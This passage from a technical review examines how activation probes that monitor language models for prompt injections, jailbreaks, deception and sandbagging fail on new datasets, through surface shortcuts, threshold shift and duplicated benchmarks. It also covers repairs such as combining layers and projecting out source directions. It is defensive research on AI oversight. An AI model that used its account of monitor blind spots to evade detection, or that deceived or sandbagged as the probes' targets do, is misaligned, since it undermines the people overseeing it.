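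The same probes would have looked excellent if tested with easier harmless prompts. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, and their AUROC for toxic prompts against Alpaca was 0.944 to 0.998. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. In these tests, changing the model version affected the probes much less than changing the prompts. Applying the probes unchanged to versions of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed the AUROC on XSTest by no more than 0.011.

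### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

A probe can also detect something real that isn't what its user needs. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five prompt-injection detectors on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. For each model, they used 2,000 attacks and the same 1,000 harmless controls. Every example had the same system message and the same fields for the user's task and external content, so the template could not reveal the label.

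- PIShield is a linear probe on the prompt's last token, trained to separate clean from injected prompts.
- J-Lens translates activations into words the model is disposed to say. A classifier then looks for attack-related concepts, partly in the first tokens of the reply.
- Attention Tracker measures how much attention at the end of the prompt goes to the external content instead of the user's task.
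- The role probe, adapted from Ye and colleagues, measures how much the external content resembles a system message in the activations.
- The exposure probe reads the activation just before the reply. It was trained on agent runs to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection.

Across all attacks, the detectors scored 0.71 to 0.84 on Qwen and 0.68 to 0.94 on Gemma. The researchers then split the attacks into those the model followed and those it did not, and compared each group with the same controls.

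| Detector | Qwen, followed | Qwen, not followed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-Lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

PIShield and J-Lens detect failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant attacks are easy for both the detector and the model to recognise, so the model ignores them. The other three detectors do better on successful attacks, perhaps because what they measure is closer to how external content influences the reply. On Gemma, PIShield has the best overall score, but Attention Tracker is better at detecting successful attacks.

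The researchers warn that wording, length, source or type of attack could also explain the split. This warning has some force because they replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma. Each strengthened version has an added sentence that presents the attacker's instruction as authoritative. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma and none of the failed ones. The added sentence cannot explain the whole split, because the detectors show the same split on Qwen, where these versions make up only 7% of the successful attacks. Training a word-count classifier to tell successful from failed attacks would show how much of the split the wording could explain.

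The harmful and harmless examples share a template, but their content is not matched. The harmless ones include an API request and an excerpt from Jordanian labour law, neither of which resembles an attacker's command. These controls rule out template shortcuts, but showing that a detector responds to malice would also require examples with harmless instructions where the attacker's command would appear.

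### When surface cues are good evidence

An operator might object that a monitor only has to catch attacks, so if attacks contain certain words, it should use them. This is partly right. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in language-understanding tasks every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because context can always change a word's meaning. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers this too broad. In restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive rating. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" can reverse the rating, because the link depends on what the word means. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the rating unchanged, and the link with "pizza" depends on who wrote the reviews and may reverse elsewhere. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) also finds that labels often depend on features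 that researchers call spurious.

The same substitution test works for a safety probe. Removing a request to send money to a stranger's account makes an injection harmless, so the request is a legitimate cue. Removing a final full stop, a benchmark's usual opening or words a generator often uses does not change the harm. Telling the two kinds of cue apart takes knowledge of the task, as Eisenstein stresses, because both predict the label equally well in the training data.

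Even a legitimate cue can stop working when attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a text classifier on one month of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and tested it on later ones from 2023. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The jailbreaks changed slowly enough that weekly retraining on the classifier's own predictions largely kept up, reducing misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But the jailbreaks and the harmless prompts came from different collections, so the low error rates may partly reflect differences between those sources. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier.

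Surface cues are therefore reasonable evidence when the training examples come from the traffic the monitor will see, both classes were collected the same way, and the operator can retrain faster than the cues change. They are unreliable when the two classes come from different sources, when the monitor moves to a new application, or when an attacker can remove the cue without weakening the attack. False alarms need a separate check because they can repeatedly affect the same people. A probe that reacts to alarming words will keep flagging nurses, security engineers and crime writers, even if its false-positive rate over all traffic looks acceptable.

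## Testing a probe on datasets it has never seen

A surface baseline can only expose a cue that someone thought to measure. Testing a probe on a dataset absent from its training can also expose cues the builder doesn't know about, because cues specific to the training datasets no longer help the probe. Probes that score almost perfectly in ordinary tests usually do much worse on unseen datasets, and on some sources they flag nearly every harmless prompt.

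### Why a random split misses the shortcut

Suppose a benchmark has four datasets, two with only attacks (A and B) and two with only harmless text (C and D). A probe might learn to separate A and B from C and D without learning anything about attacks. A random split puts texts from every dataset in both the training and test sets, as with AdvBench and Alpaca, so this probe would classify every test text correctly, even if all four datasets were twice as large.

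Now the researcher trains on A, C and D and tests on B. Nothing in the training data links B's style to a label. The probe will classify B's texts as harmful only if they resemble A's more than C's and D's, and that resemblance could be in content, length, format or author. A good score on B therefore rules out the explanation that the probe has merely learned to recognise B, but it does not prove that the probe detects harm.

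### The test step by step

The leave-one-dataset-out test repeats this for every dataset in a benchmark of K datasets:

1. Merge datasets that come from the same source.
2. Leave out dataset i and train a probe on the other K − 1.
3. Score every text in dataset i with that probe.
4. Put dataset i back, leave out the next one, and continue until each has been left out once.

This gives K results, one for each dataset:

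result_i = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the probe trained without dataset Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy or AUROC. AUROC needs both harmful and harmless texts. For a dataset with only attacks, researchers usually report the share that the probe catches at a fixed threshold, and for a dataset with only harmless text, the share that it leaves alone.

Some studies also pool the scores from all K rounds and compute one AUROC. That figure compares scores from different probes, so it can be low even if each probe ranks its own test set well. It also doesn't show which datasets the probes did poorly on, so the separate results for each round are more useful.

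The left-out dataset should not influence the choice of layer, token position or threshold. Fomin chose each model's layer and position by average accuracy on left-out datasets, which probably inflates the results below slightly.

### From 0.996 to 0.912

Fomin ran the test on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. Two datasets shared a system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 rounds. The probes were logistic regressions on a single token's activation.

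| Model | AUROC in five-fold cross-validation | AUROC with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model give 16.9. On Llama, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt scores higher than an attack rises from 0.4% to 8.8%.

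Official test sets come from the same source as the training sets, so they don't show how well a probe works on a dataset it has never seen. Six of the datasets have official test sets, and the Llama probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on them. On Mosscap, a collection of password-extraction attempts, it classified 99.5% of the official test prompts correctly. A probe trained without Mosscap correctly classified 79.4% of the benchmark's capped sample of Mosscap prompts. The corresponding accuracies were 94.5% and 69.1% on Jayavibhav, a prompt-injection dataset, but differed by only 1.2 points on SafeGuard.

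Fomin looked separately at the six datasets with both classes to find out whether the eleven single-class datasets explain the whole gap. On five of the six, the size-weighted average gap was 12.5 points, and individual gaps ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. The sixth, BIPIA, is 95% attacks, and including it raises the average to 41.1 points. Single-class datasets are therefore not the whole cause, but they may still contribute, because the probes tested on mixed datasets had single-class ones in their training data. A mixed dataset can also have shortcuts, for example if its creators took attacks from one website and harmless prompts from another.

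Accuracy varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The Llama probe classified 99.6% of the harmless instructions in Dolly correctly and caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool responses, but it caught only 42.8% of HarmBench. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A probe's average accuracy is therefore a weak guide to how well it will work on a new source.

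A gap doesn't prove that the probe used a shortcut, either. Leaving out a dataset removes its style from the training data, but it may also remove a kind of attack. Mosscap supplies all of the benchmark's password-extraction attacks, so the fall to 79.4% could mean that the probe had relied on Mosscap's format or that it had no other examples of such attacks to learn from. Checkervarty's experiments showed that a probe can need examples of each kind even when no shortcut is involved.

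### A larger replication

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and five probe designs. In ordinary cross-validation, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. Only seven of the left-out datasets had both classes, and on those the average AUROC ranged from 0.814 for the linear probe to 0.918 for one that uses attention to weight all the tokens in a message. More datasets and more complex probes did not close the gap. The linear probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.164 across the seven datasets, so its average over so few datasets is not very precise.

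The worst failures were false alarms on harmless conversations in which a model uses tools. The linear probe classified only 0.4% of APIGen-MT and 7.3% of xLAM correctly, flagging nearly all of both datasets. The attention probe classified 99.5% of xLAM correctly but only 2.8% of APIGen-MT. David and colleagues attribute such failures to drift in the scale of the scores. The training mix may also have contributed, since its two agent benchmarks consist almost entirely of attacks.

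### Telling datasets apart

Fomin's classifier identified which of 18 datasets a text came from with 89.1% accuracy on raw activations from the last layer and 96.6% on sparse-autoencoder features. Random guessing would be 5.6% accurate. The autoencoder computes its features from layer 27's activations, and a classifier trained on those raw activations was only 86.4% accurate. The autoencoder cannot add information about the dataset, so it must make the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

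Fomin's datasets differ in obvious ways, since some contain e-mails and others tool calls. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) set the harder task of telling apart seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots. They removed telltale markers such as privacy placeholders and hid the chatbots' replies. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B still identified the right collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The idea comes from computer vision, where Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that a classifier could often tell which dataset a photograph came from.

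Suh and Chang also selected conversations so that two collections matched in topic, purpose, type of follow-up message, number of turns and length. Accuracy at telling pairs of collections apart fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%. In a comparison of three collections, a classifier given only turn and word counts reached 38.8%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while the probe reached 72.5%. Balancing a safety dataset by topic and length is still worthwhile, but it will leave most of the signal that identifies the source.

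### Features that depend on one dataset

To see which parts of a probe depend on particular datasets, Fomin trained it on sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw activations. The autoencoder turns an activation h into a longer vector

z = σ(W·h + b),

where W and b are learned and σ sets most of the results to zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 numbers become 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active on an average token. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as role-play or e-mail headers. The probe gives each feature j a weight w_j.

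Fomin then compared this weight with the weights from the leave-one-dataset-out rounds. A feature's retention is

r_j = minᵢ (w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j),

where w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight in the probe trained without dataset i. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 2 as 2. Take a feature with a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. If its weight is 1.9 without dataset A, 0.3 without B and 2.2 without C, the ratios are 0.95, 0.15 and 1.10, and its retention is 0.15. The weight depends heavily on B. If the three weights were 1.9, 1.6 and 2.1 instead, its retention would be 0.80.

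Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as active on one class as on the other, so comparing how often each feature is active on attacks and on harmless prompts would have missed them. However, low retention doesn't always mean that a feature is spurious. More of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap than on any other dataset, and a feature that correctly responds to requests for a password would also lose most of its weight without Mosscap. It would therefore be more accurate to call these features "dependent on one dataset" than "shortcuts".

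Removing all the Llama shortcuts lowered the average AUROC on mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently carried much of the same information, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap.

### Why the standard repairs failed

The directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that detect harm. Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best predict which dataset a text came from. These directions contained 9.2% of the squared length of the safety probe's weight vector, compared with the 0.4% expected for 16 random directions out of 4,096.

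Some overlap between harm and source signals is inevitable in this benchmark. A direction that detects real harm also helps tell AdvBench from Dolly, because one contains only harmful requests and the other only harmless ones. When Fomin removed the 16 directions and retrained the probe, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, but it rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

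Fomin tried several other repairs from research on domain generalisation, which aims to make classifiers work on new sources.

| Repair | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a dataset classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting examples by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
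| Balancing the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

In adversarial training, a network learns to transform the activations so that one classifier can still detect attacks but another can't identify the dataset. The same overlap limits this method, because removing information about the dataset also removes some information about harm. The results were also unstable, with a gain of 13 points on BIPIA and a loss of 9 on Mosscap. Fomin did not tune the method exhaustively, so a better version may exist.

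Reweighting and balancing fail because the benchmark has no harmless prompts in AdvBench's style, and changing how much existing examples count can't add them. That requires new data, such as the matched negatives described earlier, which Fomin did not test.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A new source can also add a constant to every score, as the e-mail format did in the example of ten prompts. This leaves the ranking within that source unchanged, but not the number of alarms. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of them. If a new source adds c to every score, the false-positive rate becomes

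1 − Φ(1.645 − c),

where Φ(z) is the share of the normal curve below z. A shift of 0.8 raises the rate from 5% to 20%. Strict thresholds suffer more in relative terms, because the same shift raises a false-positive rate of 1% to 6.4%.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a direction for detecting compliance, and a threshold, on each of 20 domains and applied them to the other 19. The average AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. A threshold set for 5% false alarms gave a median false alarm rate of 7% on the other domains, but the rate at the 95th percentile was 26% to 31%, five or six times the intended rate.

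Low accuracy at a fixed threshold can come from a shift in the probe's scores, less reliable ranking of harmful prompts above harmless ones, or both. One probe that Wang and colleagues trained on Gemma-3-27B was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from its two training datasets. On unseen datasets, it flagged 10% of Dolly's harmless instructions and none of HarmBench's harmful requests. Without an AUROC, it isn't clear how much a new threshold would help.

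David and colleagues separated the threshold problem from the ranking problem by resetting the threshold on each left-out dataset so that the probe flagged exactly 1% of the harmless prompts. Their linear probe still caught only 38.9% of attacks on average, compared with 97.4% in ordinary cross-validation. The probe had also become worse at ranking attacks above harmless prompts, which changing the threshold could not fix.

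### Thresholds on real users' prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured threshold shift on prompts from real users. The researchers tested several jailbreak detectors on four chat models and twelve families of attack. One detector was a linear probe trained on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, with 300 of the harmless ones from Dolly. They set its threshold to flag 5% of 200 other Dolly prompts, then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real conversations. They also tried a threshold set to flag 5% of separate ToxicChat prompts.

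| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False alarms on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The intended rate was 5%, but the actual rates were two to five times as high. Because the threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but the actual rates were all higher than that. Tehabsim and colleagues found that Dolly prompts got lower scores than real users' prompts, which lowered the threshold. For the linear probe, part of the reason may be that its training data included Dolly prompts as harmless examples, which taught it to give Dolly's style a low score. That cannot be the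 only reason, because a detector that does not use Dolly as a reference also exceeded 5% on all four models.

The last two columns show that the probe caught more attacks at the threshold that produced the extra false alarms. Once the threshold reflected real users' prompts, the probe on Llama-2 missed 29.5% of attacks instead of 4.6%.

A small change in a detector's threshold can greatly affect how many attacks of one type it catches. A detector called MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples. On Llama-2, it usually scored harmful requests with an appended attack suffix higher than harmless prompts (AUROC 0.942). At its original threshold, it caught 11% of these attacks, with a false-positive rate of 5.4%. The missed attacks had similar scores just below that threshold, so a slightly lower one caught all of them, with a false-positive rate of 7.6%.

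Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful examples with ones resembling the suffix attacks. With a new threshold, MTK's detection of these attacks on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average over the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, both figures fell. Adding examples of an attack missed in testing can therefore help, but the builder has to retest the others.

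### One million inputs

Suppose the linear probe on Llama-2 monitors a million inputs, of which 10,000 (1%) are attacks spread evenly over the twelve families and the other 990,000 are harmless. The table uses the rates that Tehabsim and colleagues measured, with ToxicChat representing the harmless inputs. The first row shows what a builder would expect after testing only on Dolly.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
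|---|---|---|---|
| Set on Dolly, expected false-positive rate of 5% | 9,540 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Set on Dolly, actual rate of 19.8% | 9,540 | 196,020 | 5% |
| Set on ToxicChat for 5%, actual rate of 4.0% | 7,050 | 39,600 | 15% |
| Set on ToxicChat for 1%, actual rate of 1.2% | 3,630 | 11,880 | 23% |

The shift raises the expected number of false alarms from 49,500 to 196,020, or about 21 for every attack caught. Setting the threshold on realistic prompts controls the number of alarms, but at the strictest setting the probe misses 64% of attacks and three quarters of its alarms are still false. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's system, which would mean 500 alarms in total.

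A threshold also needs enough harmless examples behind it. Suppose a builder sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. The chance that the true false-positive rate is above α is then at most (1 − α)^m. To keep that chance below δ, the builder needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives a minimum of 59 examples for a rate of 5% with 95% confidence. The same formula gives 299 for a rate of 1%. Ten steps from one agent task don't count as ten independent examples, but each step is another chance for a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 5% per step and errors are independent, the monitor would raise at least one false alarm on 40% of harmless ten-step tasks.

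The same paper shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still fail at a strict threshold. On simulated agent tasks, one activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action.

### Datasets that are not really separate

Leaving out a dataset tests a probe on a new source only if the remaining datasets don't contain the same material. Safety benchmarks often reuse material from one another. According to *TwinBreak* (2025), for example, many of the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench come from HarmBench. A researcher who leaves out one of the two may still train the probe on some of the test prompts.

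Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the benchmark had exact copies in another dataset. All of these duplicated prompts were harmless. When the test leaves out only one of the datasets that contain a prompt, the probe still trains on a copy of it, so the measured false-positive rates are probably too low. Fomin expects removing the copies to widen the gap.

Finding near-copies requires a more tolerant search. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) break each prompt into overlapping five-character sequences and compare the resulting sets. They group two prompts together if at least about 80% of the sequences that occur in either prompt occur in both, and they keep each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The difference between scores with and without this grouping shows how much the near-copies had raised them. The same search can also find prompts that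 two datasets label differently.

Removing copies does not guarantee good results on new sources. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found no near-copies between the datasets used to test three text-based injection detectors. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms on one dataset, the detectors still missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack.

A search for copies will also miss datasets whose prompts differ but come from the same generator or template. Leaving out related datasets together is a stricter test. When Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench, the probe caught 44.6% of their harmful requests, down from 71.1%. Leaving out the whole category of jailbreaks or of indirect injections lowered accuracy by only about one point. The large fall may mean that AdvBench and HarmBench share a style. But they are also the benchmark's two collections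 of direct harmful requests, so the fall may again reflect missing coverage.

A dataset classifier can help find undocumented relationships between datasets. In Suh and Chang's study, a classifier separated two releases of WildChat with only 62.8% accuracy, even after the researchers had removed duplicates, but separated two collections of shared conversations with 86.8% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to imitate users, performance tended to drop more from one collection to another when the two were easier to tell apart. A builder can run the classifier on each pair of datasets, comparing only texts with the same safety label, and if its accuracy on a pair is low, leave both datasets out of training together.

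## Improving a probe without new training data

New training examples are often the best way to fix a probe that fails on unseen datasets, but a team can't always get them. Real cases of deception, for example, are rare and hard to label. Without new examples, the team can still restrict the probe to part of the activations or change the text that the model processes. Both approaches have improved results on unseen datasets, though some of the largest gains relied on labels that a user would not have.

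### Alarms on honest replies

Deception probes show why such repairs are needed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who built a widely used set of them in 2025, acknowledge that the probes can detect the topic of deception rather than deception itself, according to *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also notes that such a probe sometimes fires on completely honest replies.

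Gupta and colleagues tested two of these probes on replies that contained falsehoods but were not meant to fool anyone. In some, the model made sarcastic remarks, gave answers in a "wrong answers only" game, or played an actor rehearsing a student's made-up excuse. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of these replies, but less than 36% of those in which the model paraphrased or translated a lie from a story. So a lie in the text is not enough to explain the alarms, and the role-play or game around it probably contributes.

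*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) isolates another cue, the instruction to be honest or to deceive. Its probes could distinguish the two instructions even when the inserted reply made no claim and so could not be a lie.

### Combining layers

The simplest change is to read activations from several layers instead of one. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) tested safety probes on nine models, leaving each of seven benchmarks out of the training data in turn. The best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.842 on the benchmark left out. Two probes that combined several layers both reached 0.889, although one used trained weights and the other only class averages. The gain therefore seems to come from the additional layers rather than the fitting method. On benchmarks that were in the training data, the probe with class averages did worse than the best single-layer probe, so testing only on those benchmarks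 would have led to choosing the probe that generalises less well.

Switching to a different layer alone may do little to improve a probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes with different settings. The choice among three layers explained 2.7% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of tokens explained 0.6%, while the choice of the pair of honest and deceptive instructions in the training data explained 70.6%.

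### Keeping only some components

A probe can also improve by using less of each activation. Principal components are perpendicular directions that describe how a set of activations varies. The activations vary most along the first component, and each later component captures the most remaining variation. Finding these components requires no labels. One component might separate sick-leave excuses from project reports, and another might separate denials from admissions. A probe trained on all the components can give weight to both differences, even if only the difference between denials and admissions is useful on other data.

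Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on 231 role-play replies by Llama-3.1-8B in scenarios where it had an opportunity to lie. They tested the probes on three other datasets. In two, the model acts as a trader and may hide its use of inside information, either in a report or when asked to confirm that it used none. In the third, called sandbagging, the model deliberately does badly on some tasks.

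They kept the first 100 components of the role-play activations and searched for a useful subset:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Add each remaining component in turn, train a probe on the role-play data using only that set, and measure its AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset.
3. Keep the component that helps most, and repeat until no component adds more than 0.001.

The search used four fifths of the target examples and tested the result on the remaining fifth. It kept an average of 15 components for the trader's report, 8 for the confirmation and 14 for sandbagging.

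| Components used by the role-play probe | AUROC, trader's report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The search came close to matching probes trained directly on the target data, which reached at least 0.936 on the two trader datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The confirmation dataset is a weak test of the method because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 there.

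The second row shows that the role-play data contain enough information to train a good probe, but not that a user without target labels could find the right components. A user who has the labels doesn't need the search, since training on them directly works slightly better.

Two obvious ways to choose the components failed. Using those with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave no better transfer than using the full activations. Using those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target worked well for the trader's report but scored below chance on sandbagging. A likely reason is that a component can be higher for deceptive replies in the role-play data but lower for them in the target data, so a weight learned from role-play pushes the score the wrong way.

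Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a method that uses no target data. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It was told to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific phrasing. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in each of two runs. A probe on those 19 components recovered 78% of the search's gain on the trader's report and 25% on sandbagging.

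The ratings are only a partial guide. The search chose five components for more than one target, and GPT-5-mini gave three of them its top rating. It gave a 3 to another, which contrasted medical and leave language with project language. The 19 components beat both the 19 with the most variation and the 81 left over, but a comparison with random sets of 19 would better show how much the ratings contribute. The evidence also comes from one model and one small training set.

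Research on truthfulness supports the idea that a useful direction can exist even when a probe fails to find it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to agree with the user. But a single linear probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every kind.

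Ying and colleagues could also predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98). They compared its weights w_A with the weights w_B of a probe trained on the target:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the target activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target texts. It helps to explain a failure, but computing it again takes a probe trained on target labels.

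### Adding a question before the probe reads

A token's activation cannot draw on later text, so the activations on a user's message may not bring together the information a monitor will need. If a developer adds a question after the message, such as whether it contains violence, the question's tokens can collect the relevant information through attention. The model then has to prepare an answer in the last token's activation, where a probe can read it before the model writes anything.

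Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, call this prompted probing. On GPT-4o, it beat an ordinary last-token probe at detecting harassment, violence and false answers, especially with few training examples. Prompted probes trained on English also worked relatively well on other languages. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather information at the last token, but did not test this directly.

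David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the added suffix matters. They took up to 2,000 prompts from each of 13 benchmarks, nine with attacks or harmful requests and four with only harmless prompts. They left out one dataset at a time and ranked its attacks against a shared pool of harmless prompts. All the suffixes opened with the same words, but one continued with an unrelated fact about the ocean and another told the model to read the message carefully. Others told it to start its response by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign", or as "A" or "B" without explaining the letters.

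The table shows averages over the nine datasets for a linear probe on the last token. The last three columns give the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Suffix | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Gemma | Caught, Llama | Caught, Qwen | Caught, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.897 | 0.942 | 0.917 | 31% | 30% | 18% |
| A or B | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.944 | 22% | 34% | 35% |
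| Malicious or benign | 0.936 | 0.947 | 0.949 | 51% | 35% | 42% |

The meaningless letters improved the ranking about as much as the real categories did. On Llama, the ocean fact and the instruction to read carefully did not improve it, so the request to classify seems to matter on that model. But at a strict threshold, the real categories worked much better than the letters on Llama and somewhat better on Gemma. Even with the real categories, the probes missed about half of the attacks or more.

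The gains also varied by dataset. With the real categories, the AUROC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama, it rose from 0.809 to 0.911 for HarmBench but fell from 0.954 to 0.935 for Jayavibhav.

The wording mattered less for probes that combine all tokens. At the main layer, the ocean fact alone produced about 72% of the real categories' average gain on Gemma and 81% on Llama, so much of the benefit for these probes comes from adding any text.

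David and Fomin found a possible explanation for Gemma's gain. Without a suffix, the directions from harmless prompts to each dataset's attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.18. With a classification suffix, it was 0.90, so a direction learned from some datasets worked much better on another. This does not explain Llama's gain, which was just as large even though its directions already transferred well without a suffix. David and Fomin acknowledge that the results do not establish that the probes detect harm. Harmless prompts that resemble attacks would be a better test.

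Asking the model a follow-up question does not remove a shortcut that the probe learned from its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" and was trained on replies to system prompts that demanded honesty or deception. Its AUROC was 0.901 when false answers came with a persona prompt, such as one for a flat-earther, and true answers came with the ordinary assistant prompt. When both kinds of answer came with the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.328, which means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

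Some bias from the context can be cancelled when the probe is used. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, ask the model whether it answered truthfully and insert "Yes." and "No." as alternative replies. They score both and subtract:

contrast = score after "Yes." − score after "No."

If the conversation's format adds 3 to both scores, the 3 cancels out, which would solve the threshold problem in the earlier e-mail example. A cue that affects the two scores differently would still influence the result.

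### Removing a source direction

A builder who knows the direction of a source signal can remove it from the activations. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, the projection is

x′ = x − (v · x)v.

Suppose the source signal is again three times as strong as the harm signal and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but the two directions now overlap. In two dimensions, let the source direction be v = (1, 0) and the harm direction u = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. If all the harmful training texts are machine-written and all the harmless ones are human, the class averages are

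u + 3v = (3.6, 0.8) and −u − 3v = (−3.6, −0.8).

A difference-of-means probe then relies mostly on the first number. Its accuracy is only 51% on new texts whose source is unrelated to the label.

To find v, the builder needs some harmless machine-written texts. Their average activation is (2.4, −0.8), and the average for harmless human texts is (−3.6, −0.8). The difference is (6, 0), which contains only the source signal. The projection sets the first number of every activation to zero. The harmful and harmless averages become (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8), and a probe trained on the projected activations is right 79% of the time.

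The projection also shortened the harm signal from 1 to 0.8, because part of it lay along v. If the cosine between the harm signal and v is c, the remaining length is √(1 − c²).

| Cosine between source and harm | Harm signal left | Accuracy after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 73% |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 61% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

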